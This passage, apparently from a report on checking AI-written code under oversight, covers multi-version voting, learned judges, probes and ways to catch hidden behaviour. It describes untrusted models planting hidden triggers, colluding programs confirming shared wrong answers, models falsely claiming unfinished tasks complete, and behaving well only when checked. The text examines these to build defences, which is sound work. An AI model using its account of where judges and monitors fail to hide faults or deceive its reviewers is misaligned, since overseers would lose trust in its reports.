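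Judging a plan's real-world effects is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a program must decide whether a plan for releasing water from a reservoir will flood the town downstream. People can agree on what counts as a flood and can see after the release whether one happened. But the right answer depends on the weather, the riverbed and what other people do, none of which is part of the program. A specification would need a mathematical model of all this, and building such a model is also the hardest part of Guaranteed Safe AI.

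A user may not know exactly what she wants until she sees an output she dislikes. Lahiri argues that only the user can decide whether a specification is right, because there is no other record of what she intended. Tests and questions can still help her notice a mistake.

### Specifying only part of what matters

When nobody can specify a whole task, an overseer can still rule out some kinds of harm, as with the limits on the human-answer predictor's outputs and network use. For a program that controls the reservoir, she could require that it never order a release above a fixed rate. She can state this limit without a model of the weather, and a proof could show that the program obeys it on every input. The limit would prevent one cause of flooding even if the rest of the program were wrong.

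An incomplete specification can catch serious errors in ordinary software too. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects.

The main objection to partial specifications is that they leave out what matters most. A program that never releases any water meets the limit on releases, but the reservoir could overflow. The overseer could add a maximum water level, but in a severe storm it may be impossible for any program to meet both conditions, and someone has to decide which one to give up. The overseer also has to think of each danger before she can write a condition against it.

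This objection is more serious when the program comes from an untrusted AI system. Tan's models learned to satisfy the stated conditions without doing the task, and a system with a harmful goal could look for a way to achieve it that no condition forbids. Adding conditions rules out some of these ways, but the overseer can't tell from the proof whether any remain.

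## Agreement between programs and preference for short ones

When nobody can specify a task completely, an overseer can ask for several programs and use an answer only if they all agree on it. She can compare outputs without knowing the right answer, so this works even on inputs where nobody can safely find it out. But agreement is good evidence only if the programs are unlikely to make the same mistake.

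### The unanimity argument

If at least one program in a set is right on a given input and all the programs return the same output, that output must be right, because the correct program returned it too. The overseer doesn't need to know which program is correct, and the correct program can differ from input to input. The task must have only one right answer per input, since two good route planners might return different shortest routes.

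A user can see whether the programs agree by running them, but she can't see whether at least one is right, which the argument assumes. Adding more programs makes this assumption more likely to be true. Adding a bad program can't make her accept a wrong answer that she would otherwise have rejected, but it can make her reject right ones. A program that always disagreed would leave her with no answers. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it lets two bad programs outvote a good one.

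The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most the chance that every program is wrong on the same input. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, that chance is one in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, it is still 1%.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter picks the majority answer. Engineers hoped that these programs would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

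Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

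Voting may still be useful despite this result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described their experiment as a test of only one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures.

Eckhardt and Lee had a mathematical explanation for why programs fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on the input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

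average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If we assume that programs fail independently, we get only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than this term alone would give.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of those and on 0.5% of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.995% of inputs overall. The table shows how often all the programs in a set would fail on the same input.

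| Programs | If failures were independent | With 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 396 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3,200 |

Two programs fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Each extra program only halves the rate of joint failure, so bringing that rate below one in a million takes 14 programs instead of three.

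Programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong answers, which the overseer would notice. But if the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", as with Barstad's human-answer predictor, two programs that are both wrong on an input always agree. In this example, two yes-or-no programs would agree on half of the hard inputs, and half of those shared answers would be wrong. Their agreement on a hard input is therefore no evidence that the answer is right.

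Adding programs whose hard inputs differ would help much more than adding similar ones. If two programs each had their own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap, they would fail together on about 1 in 13,400 inputs, which is less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to programs written by different methods and argued that such differences could improve reliability.

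An overseer can't just assume that her programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million runs. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take 300 million tests, as many as it would take to confirm that a single program fails that rarely.

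### Shared errors between AI models

AI systems make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 69 programs, produced by combining five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

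Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three. But a smaller circle can sometimes contain the points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 2. If the radius limit were 2.2, the faulty programs would wrongly report that the points don't fit.

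Changing the agent or language often did not prevent this mistake. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures, but 10,296 of these contained at least two programs that never failed, so the majority was always correct. Among the 7,000 groups with fewer than two such programs, voting removed every failure in only 1,548, or 22%.

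Requiring all 48 programs to agree would have done better. No wrong answer could have passed, because 27 programs were always right. The programs failed about 18,600 times in total, so at most 1.9% of inputs made any program fail, and the overseer would have accepted an answer on the rest. But an overseer without an oracle wouldn't know that 27 programs were always right. Ron and colleagues needed a reference program to learn that.

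In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. They generated programs with 12 models in five languages and discarded those that failed three basic tests. On average, a remaining program had an 88% chance of passing every further test for its problem. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and among five to 91%.

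That is less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of that possible improvement. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pair of models reached only 97%, while the better of the two reached 98% alone.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs. Programs that failed different tests also often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same fault of using a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged.

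Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so newer ones may share fewer faults. Ron and colleagues tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but on only one task.

### Measuring disagreement

An overseer can use disagreement to decide which programs to reject. Semantic entropy measures how much a set of programs disagree. She runs them on the same inputs, groups those whose outputs all match, and calculates

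H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of programs in each group. If six programs all behave alike, H is 0. If they split into two groups of three, H is 1.

A model can repeat the same mistake every time, which gives a wrong answer low entropy. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had two small models each write six programs for easy problems from LiveCodeBench. They looked at the problems on which at least three of the six programs were wrong. On 31% of these for one model and 49% for the other, at least five programs made the same mistake. When three of the six programs came from each model, this happened on only 6%.

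Ensemble semantic entropy is the entropy of a set of programs drawn from more than one model. One test of it used a threshold that let through 5% of wrong programs. At that threshold, adding programs from a second model raised the share of right programs that passed from 40% to 72% for one model, from 18% to 49% for another and from 41% to 60% for a third.

Letting through 5% of wrong programs can still be dangerous if most programs are wrong. If 80% are wrong and the method accepts 72% of the right ones, about 22% of the accepted programs will be wrong. The benefit also depended on which models were combined. Adding a model from another family to gpt-oss-20B made entropy a much better predictor of correctness, but adding the smaller gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B made almost no difference.

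### Comparing solutions to different problems

Taking the most common answer can fail badly when a model often repeats one mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made one particular mistake 23% of the time. Two of its programs would both be correct with probability 0.07², or 0.49%, and would both make that mistake with probability 0.23², or 5.3%. Agreement between them is therefore about 11 times as likely to come from the shared mistake as from two correct programs.

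The semantic triangulation method has the model also solve a related problem that probably needs a different algorithm. For example, if the task is to convert numbers to Roman numerals, the related problem could be to convert Roman numerals back to numbers. The overseer can then check whether converting each number to a numeral and back gives the original number. If the first program turns 4 into "IIII", a correct second program will reject it.

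A reading program might convert both "IIII" and "IV" to 4, so the incorrect "IIII" would go unnoticed. Dai and colleagues therefore also require that the reading program never convert two different numerals to the same number. Each mistake in one program then matches only one possible mistake in the other.

This helps if a common mistake on one problem matches a rare mistake on the other. Suppose the mistake that the model makes 23% of the time matches one that it makes only 1% of the time on the related problem, and the model solves each problem correctly 7% of the time. The probability of getting the matching pair of mistakes is then 0.23 × 0.01, or 0.23%, compared with 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.49%, for a correct pair.

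Dai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how models make mistakes, some transformation of this kind beats comparing solutions to the same problem. The proof doesn't show that reversing a problem is such a transformation, so they tested reversal on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Programs with a match were 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than programs that passed the best alternative check. Translating the problem into Chinese helped little, probably because the model still used the same algorithm.

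The method can still accept a wrong program. In half of these cases, the solutions to the original and reversed problems shared an error, often because the model's solution to the reversed problem called its solution to the original one.

An untrusted AI system could also do this on purpose. It could write an adder that returns 5 for 68 and 57, and a subtractor that returns 68 for 5 and 57, so that each confirms the other's wrong answer. Copies of the same system might choose the same exception without communicating, because they reason alike. Barstad's proposal is meant to make such hidden exceptions difficult to include.

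### Wiggle room

Barstad starts with requirements, meaning any rules for approving or rejecting a program. A requirement can concern the program's outputs or its text, such as its length or the building blocks it uses. The overseer can apply these rules without knowing the right answer for every input.

As with a formal specification, the requirements leave some behavior open if two programs could meet them all and still disagree on some input. If the overseer uses a score instead of fixed rules, she can ask whether two programs that both score at least, say, 80% of the maximum could disagree on some input.

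The unanimity argument extends to every program that meets the requirements, including those nobody has written. If all these programs give the same output for each input and at least one of them is correct, they are all correct. The overseer could make the same argument about a formal specification that permits only one output per input, but here nobody has to define the right output.

The person judging the programs can't compare every possible one, so Barstad suggests rewarding AI systems for finding two that give different outputs for the same input. He expects this to work because training favours systems that find such pairs when they exist. However, failing to find a pair doesn't prove that none exists, just as failing to find a counterexample in a contest doesn't prove that there isn't one.

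Barstad developed the idea mainly for judging arguments. In his draft *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, AI systems break an argument into small steps, and other programs predict whether people would accept each step. The overseer then asks for one argument for a claim and one for its opposite. If people would accept every step of both, their acceptance is no reason to believe either conclusion.

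### Requirements on the requirements

AI systems could also propose the requirements, but a system could then propose one that stops programs from disagreeing by forcing a wrong answer. For example, under a rule that a leap-year function must return "true" for 2100, all programs that meet the requirement agree about that year, but 2100 is not a leap year.

Barstad's solution is for the overseer to set rules for the requirements too, and look for wiggle room at that level. She considers every program that meets at least one requirement the rules permit. If the rules permit a requirement that 2100 be a leap year, they probably also permit a requirement that it not be one. Programs that meet these two requirements contradict each other, which shows her that the rules let someone choose the answer.

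She could then limit the length of requirements or forbid them from mentioning particular years, which leaves little room for hidden preferences. People can add more levels (Barstad gives an example with four), but they have to write the top-level rules themselves. If those rules favour the same wrong answer in every permitted requirement, no contradiction will reveal it.

### Rewards for brevity, generality and shared subroutines

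Among programs that are right on the tested range, Barstad suggests rewarding properties that make deliberate exceptions costly:

- **Brevity:** An exception usually needs extra code. In Python, adding " or y==48731" to a leap-year function creates a hidden trigger and makes the function 12 characters longer.
- **Generality:** The least general program has a separate rule for every input. One possible measure is how often a random change to the code affects only a small share of outputs, which would suggest that the code contains special cases.
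- **Shared subroutines:** Programs for several tasks use the same parts, and people can check every output for some of those tasks. Barstad compares this to building a car that fails only in rare conditions from parts that other, thoroughly tested vehicles also use.

AI systems could compete for these rewards. One would claim to have found the shortest program for a task, and another would win by producing a shorter one that is also right on the tested range. This competition can prove that a program isn't the shortest, but not that it is, since no algorithm can find the shortest program for every task.

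A length limit also doesn't distinguish hidden exceptions from real ones. Suppose the tests for a leap-year program cover only the years from 1901 to 2099. The program "y%4<1", which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, passes them all and is much shorter than the full rule. Rewarding brevity would remove the rule about centuries along with a trigger for 48,731.

### Testing whether the rewards work

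Barstad proposes finding out when such rewards can be trusted by experimenting inside the evaluable range:

1. Choose a task for which people can judge the output on many inputs.
2. Treat only some of those inputs as the tested range.
3. Have AI systems compete for the rewards, with penalties only for mistakes in the tested range.
4. Check whether the winning programs are also right on the other inputs.
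5. Repeat with other tasks and tested ranges, and look for rules that predict when the rewards force right answers.

For the leap-year function, the result would depend heavily on which years are tested. If the tests cover 1901 to 2099, the shortest program that passes checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. If the tests use 300 years drawn at random from 1 to 10,000, that program will fail at least one test about 90% of the time, so the shortest program that passes would usually be a different one.

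An overseer who held back only random inputs would be too optimistic, because the inputs she most needs to know about are not a random sample. For the human-answer predictor, those inputs are all arguments written by AI systems. So her trials should leave out whole kinds of input, as the range from 1901 to 2099 does.

Even then, she is relying on behaviour being similar in the trials and in real use. No number of successful trials would give a bound for a task unlike any of them. An AI system could also behave well whenever it recognised that people could check the held-back inputs. Barstad suggests measuring whether AI systems can tell if a subroutine is handling an input from inside or outside the tested range, and rewarding programs in which they can't.

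### The Occam bound

Statistics gives a separate reason to prefer short programs, which does not depend on anyone's motives. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits. If one of them has a failure rate above ε, it passes m random tests with probability at most

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

The chance that any of the 2^L programs has such a failure rate and still passes is therefore at most 2^L · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

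ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that passes all m tests has a failure rate of at most ε. For 1,000 bits, 100,000 tests and 95% confidence,

ε = (693.1 + 3.0)/100,000 ≈ 0.7%.

This is the earlier correction for choosing among k candidates, with k = 2^L. It holds even if the author saw all the tests before writing the program, because it covers every program the author could have written at that length. The overseer must choose the length and the programming language before drawing the tests.

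The bound is weak for long programs. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters. At 30 characters a line, Claude's 100,000-line C compiler would be 24 million bits long, and a 1% bound would require about 1.7 billion tests. If the overseer can draw new tests after receiving the program, the 3/n rule gives a 1% bound after only 300 tests.

Any library the program uses counts towards its length, unless someone fixed the library before drawing the tests. In Barstad's plan, short scoring programs call large external systems that predict people's answers. The length limit would not include those systems, so the bound would be no reason to trust them if their developers had already used the tests.

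Like the 3/n bound, the Occam bound covers only inputs from the distribution that produced the tests, so it gives no protection against someone who knows a hidden trigger.

### When the shortest program is wrong

Barstad's example of a reward that works is a contest to write the shortest program for the area of a square. If the tests use sides of length 2 and 3, "s*s" passes, and no other Python formula that short does. "s*s" is also right for every other length. With only the test for length 2, "s+s" would pass too, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. The two formulas give different areas for length 3, so the wiggle room would show that the overseer needs another test.

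Now suppose the task is to return a prime number larger than n, and the tests cover n = 0 to 39. The short program n² + n + 41 passes all 40 tests. For n = 39, it returns 1,601, which is prime. For n = 40, it returns

40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41²,

which is not. A program that always returns 97 is even shorter. It is right up to n = 96 and wrong for every larger number.

A correct program for this task has to search for a prime, which takes more code than either shortcut. For the area of a square, the correct program is the shortest one that passes the tests. Preferring the shortest program therefore works when the correct rule is simpler than every wrong rule that fits the tests, but the overseer usually can't know in advance whether it is.

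She could catch the mistake at n = 40 by checking whether each output is prime, but many tasks have no such check. Random tests on inputs from 0 to 39 would not reveal it, however many she ran. The Occam bound would be valid for those 40 inputs but would not apply to n = 40.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Barstad accepts that low wiggle room does not guarantee right answers. Requirements leave little wiggle room whether they force right answers or wrong ones. If an overseer asks for the shortest program that is right for the years 1901 to 2099, the programs that qualify may all treat 2100 as a leap year. The unanimity argument then fails because the correct program is too long to be among them.

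He hopes to find requirements that leave so little freedom in how to meet them that right answers are likely, such as rules that are hard to meet without solving the task properly. His experiments with held-back inputs are meant to measure how likely. This is a reasonable way to look for evidence, but the result would still be a judgement about similar tasks, far less certain than a proof.

The draft reports no trial of the scheme. Barstad calls the draft outdated and half-finished, and doubts that the method would work well with present-day AI systems. He thinks it has a good chance of working in theory but could fail in practice because time and computing power are limited. The experiments on agreement between AI-written programs test only part of the idea, since none of them rewards short or general programs. Wei and colleagues even chose the longest program when several agreed.

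Researchers could run a small trial with current models. The models would compete to write short programs for tasks with known answers, and the researchers would count how often the winning programs gave correct answers on inputs outside the tested range. This could show whether preferring short programs removes more hidden triggers than real exceptions.

The human-answer predictor is likely to be a difficult case. Whatever makes a person fall for a manipulative argument may have no effect on their answers to ordinary questions. A predictor that left it out would be shorter and could still pass every test. The shortest predictors might then all predict that the person would reject an argument that would in fact persuade them.

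## Models trained to judge programs

An overseer who has no specification and can't work out the right answers can still ask another AI model, called a learned judge, whether a program is correct. The judge needs only a description of the task in words, so she can use it even where nobody knows how to write a proof or a certificate. But its verdict comes with no guarantee, and she can trust it only as far as its record on similar cases justifies.

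Many learned judges read the program's code, while others get only inputs and the outputs the program returned. Researchers have also tried to use signals inside the model that wrote a program to predict whether the program is correct.

### Judges that read the code

The simplest judge is a general language model prompted with the task, the program and a request for a verdict. Developers have also trained models specifically for judging. One of these, AceCodeRM, returns a score and was trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs written by GPT-4o.

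Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, compared 26 judges of both kinds. They had strong models write several programs for each of many contest problems and ran them on the problems' tests. They then paired programs that had passed every test with programs that had failed at least one. The judge had to pick the correct program in each pair without running either, so guessing would score 50%.

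| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6% | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 47.8% | 71.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 70.3% | 49.2% | 57.8% |

A pair counted as hard if many of the strongest models misjudged it, so the low scores on hard pairs are partly a result of how the pairs were chosen. Qwen3-8B, a small general model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, beat AceCodeRM-32B, which is four times as large and was trained specifically as a judge. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably judge better.

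Details unrelated to correctness affected the verdicts. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Judges averaged 71.4% when they received the author's comments and explanations, compared with 69.3% for code without comments. Comments help if the author is honest, but an untrusted author could write comments that mislead the judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

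The judges also had more trouble with programs written by a stronger model. In a harder version of the test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 81.9% of problems when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, but only 42.5% when Gemini wrote them itself. This may be partly because the test left out problems on which all five attempts were right, so the problems that remained for the stronger model were harder.

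An overseer usually has only one program to judge, which is harder than comparing two. When Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the comparisons ended in a tie. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether single programs met their requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. When one model had to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty programs on two benchmarks but rejected more of the correct ones.

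Other judges are too lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three judges accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of wrong programs. Requiring all three to approve would still have let through 16.4% of wrong programs, 2.38 times as many as if the judges' errors were independent.

Verdicts also varied widely in two other papers. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the prompt's wording. In *Delulu* (2026), four judges assessed a correct and an incorrect way to fill a gap in existing code. The best judge assessed both correctly in 56% to 90% of cases, although nobody had yet run the code to confirm which completions were wrong.

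### Judges that receive only inputs and outputs

A judge that reads a program may follow what the code does instead of working out what it should do. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, give an example of a coin game between Alice and Bob. The task description says that Alice moves first, so she should win on one input. A judge that read the faulty code worked through that input, repeated the program's answer that Bob wins, and approved the program.

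Their method, TRAILS, keeps the code away from the judge:

1. A model reads the task description and lists three kinds of situation the program should handle.
2. For each situation, it writes up to three inputs.
3. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs and discards any that make it crash.
4. The model receives the description, one input and the program's output, and decides whether the output is right.
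5. TRAILS approves the program if the model accepts a large enough share of the outputs, such as 80%.

Tambon and Papadakis tested TRAILS with three models on two sets of contest programs, one written by an older language model (LiveCodeBench) and one by people (CoCoClaNeL). They scored its verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If half the programs are wrong and the judge errs equally often on right and wrong ones, accuracy a gives a coefficient of 2a − 1, so 0.66 corresponds to 83% accuracy and 0.25 to about 62%.

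| Model | LiveCodeBench, reading the code | LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | CoCoClaNeL, reading the code | CoCoClaNeL, TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.612 | 0.661 | 0.186 | 0.246 |
| Devstral-Small-24B | 0.463 | 0.508 | 0.212 | 0.261 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.464 | 0.606 | 0.332 | 0.431 |

TRAILS did better in all six comparisons but used 12 to 22 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The scores may be slightly too high, because Tambon and Papadakis chose the 80% threshold after seeing the results.

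TRAILS's rejections were more reliable than its approvals. It was run three times on each program. With Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, it rejected 54 programs at least once, and 53 of these (98%) were wrong and rejected all three times. It approved 95 programs at least once, but only 57 of these (60%) were correct and approved all three times. On CoCoClaNeL, the corresponding shares were 75% for rejections and 35% for approvals.

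Discarding inputs that cause crashes can hide a fault. One program was supposed to turn a number x into a number y in as few steps as possible, but it called itself forever whenever x was greater than y. TRAILS discarded all those inputs as invalid, and the judge approved the program's outputs on the rest. An overseer can avoid this by deciding for herself which inputs are valid and counting any crash on them as a failure.

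The number of tests is also small. Even if the judge made no mistakes, passing nine random tests would show with 95% confidence only that a program's failure rate is below 28%. A leap-year function written to fail only for the year 48,731 would almost certainly pass, although someone who read the code might notice the unusual number.

### Signals from inside the model

When a language model reads or writes a program, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers. To train one, researchers record the hidden states for many programs, run the programs on tests to label them right or wrong, and fit the formula to the labels.

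In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether each was correct. These verdicts were accurate 57% to 74% of the time, averaged over right and wrong programs. The researchers also compared probes with each model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the answer "yes". They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

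| Model and signal | Same programming language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

In the language they were trained on, the probes did much better than confidence. In a new language, the gpt-oss-20b probe lost all of that advantage and the Qwen3-Coder probe lost most of it.

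Much of what the probes detected was the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used the hidden state from just before the model began to write scored 0.891, while one that used the hidden state after the model had read the finished program scored 0.886. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. Such signals could help an overseer decide which tasks need more testing, but would help little in choosing among programs for one task.

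Predicting whether the model's own verdict was right was harder. For this task, Campos and colleagues also tried searching for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. Their method copies a small part of the state from one run into another and checks whether the verdict changes to match. A probe on this part scored 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe. The method had no reliable advantage for gpt-oss-20b. In some of that model's layers, copying produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on the same part was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the verdict was true.

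The labels also limit what any probe can learn. If the tests miss a program's hidden trigger, the program gets the label "right", so training on such labels doesn't teach a probe to treat triggers as faults.

### Automated review at OpenAI

OpenAI has trained a model to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model finds more serious problems and raises fewer false alarms when it can search the whole codebase and run code. The model checks every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

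Engineers respond to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments by changing the code, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. These figures show that engineers find the reviewer useful, but not how often it is right, since an engineer can follow a mistaken comment or dismiss a correct one. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found after an hour's work that it was correct.

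The figures also say nothing about faults that the reviewer misses, because a missed fault produces no comment. OpenAI accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, since engineers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. The reviewer should comment only if this quantity is positive:

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 20% chance of being right and would save an hour if it is. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The expected saving is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment. But if the fault could cause 1,000 hours of damage, even a 1% chance is worth reporting, because the expected saving is 600 − 10 − 19.8, or about 570 minutes. An overseer who fears a hidden failure should therefore set the reviewer to report far more suspicions than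 an engineer would want in daily work.

OpenAI's code reviewer and its code-writing system, Codex, use the same model. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Engineers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. They interpret this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work. This comparison would not reveal a fault that the model misses both when writing code and when reviewing it.

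### Judging the judge

A learned judge is itself a trained program that people have tested on a limited range of cases. If the overseer uses a second model to check how well the first one judges, she then has to check the second. She can stop this regress only with something she can establish without relying on another model's judgment, such as a test whose answer she knows, a proof or her own careful reading.

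The 3/n bound applies to judges too, but only for programs from the same source as those used to test the judge. Training or selecting programs with the judge changes the source, so the bound no longer covers them. If a judge accepts 26% of wrong programs and its verdicts are independent, an author who keeps submitting different wrong programs will get one accepted within ten tries about 95% of the time.

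Training against a judge can have a similar effect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained a model on the approval of a judge that had no access to right answers. A larger judge from the same family still accepted 77% of the errors this training produced. The original judge still accepted about 72% of wrong answers when told to work out the answer itself and to reject when uncertain.

### Two reporters with the same score

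In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described a version of this problem that more testing cannot solve. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the room will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone, while people watching the camera believe it is still there. The people want to train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions about what the system knows.

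People can train the reporter only on cases where they know what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in that training:

- A direct translator answers according to what the system knows.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe from the available evidence, and gives that answer.

When people can tell what happened, their belief matches the facts, so the two reporters give identical answers. If both are right on all of the training cases, those cases are equally likely under either reporter, and training does not change the odds between them, no matter how many cases of the same kind are added. Tests that use only numbers below 57 likewise cannot distinguish addition from quus.

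Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and are fooled in 100 of them, the direct translator matches 9,900 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000. The Center considered several ways to favour direct translators, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and described for each one a situation in which it could fail.

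The same difficulty arises in judging programs. Suppose an AI system has information that its leap-year function is wrong for the year 48,731, and the overseer trains a reporter to report whether the function is right for a given year. A direct translator would answer "no" for that year, but a human simulator would answer "yes", because someone who had seen only the passed tests would believe the function was right. Campos and colleagues cite evidence that a similar problem can occur with probes, which may learn to track the model's own judgement instead of actual correctness.

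Barstad's human-answer predictor is unusual in that it is meant to be a human simulator. He wants to predict whether a person would accept an argument, so a reporter of whether the argument is sound would not serve his purpose. But the overseer also needs to know whether the predictor is accurate on arguments that nobody should read, and a model that judges the predictor could contain either a human simulator or a reporter of what is true.

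### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers hope that a judge trained on easy cases will also be right on hard ones. They can test this by holding back hard cases whose answers they know. They often measure the performance gap recovered. If a judge scores 60% on hard cases before training, 75% after training on easy cases and 80% after training on hard cases, then training on easy cases has recovered 15 of the possible 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

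Campos and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another. LiveCodeBench consists of contest puzzles, and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use existing libraries. The table shows how much of a probe's advantage over guessing remained for Qwen3-Coder when the probe was trained on the other benchmark.

| What the probe predicts | Learned on puzzles, used on practical tasks | Learned on practical tasks, used on puzzles |
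|---|---|---|
| Whether the program is correct | 83% | 57% |
| Whether the model's verdict is correct | None | 8% |

Even a probe trained on the practical tasks scored only 0.688 on them, so the 83% is less impressive than it looks. The practical tasks also differ from the puzzles in kind, not just in difficulty.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments give less controlled evidence. AceCodeRM, which learned from GPT-4o's mistakes, did little better than guessing on the subtler mistakes of later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 100% on an older benchmark of judges but 82% on the newer pairs. In both cases, results on easier material would have made an overseer too confident in the judge.

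All of these researchers knew the answers to the hard cases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure generalisation directly on a task whose results nobody can evaluate. They suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would supervise an AI system, and experts would then check whether the supervision had worked. This is a good test of a training method, but generalising from questions non-experts can judge to questions only experts can judge may be unlike generalising from those to questions that no person can answer.

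### Critics

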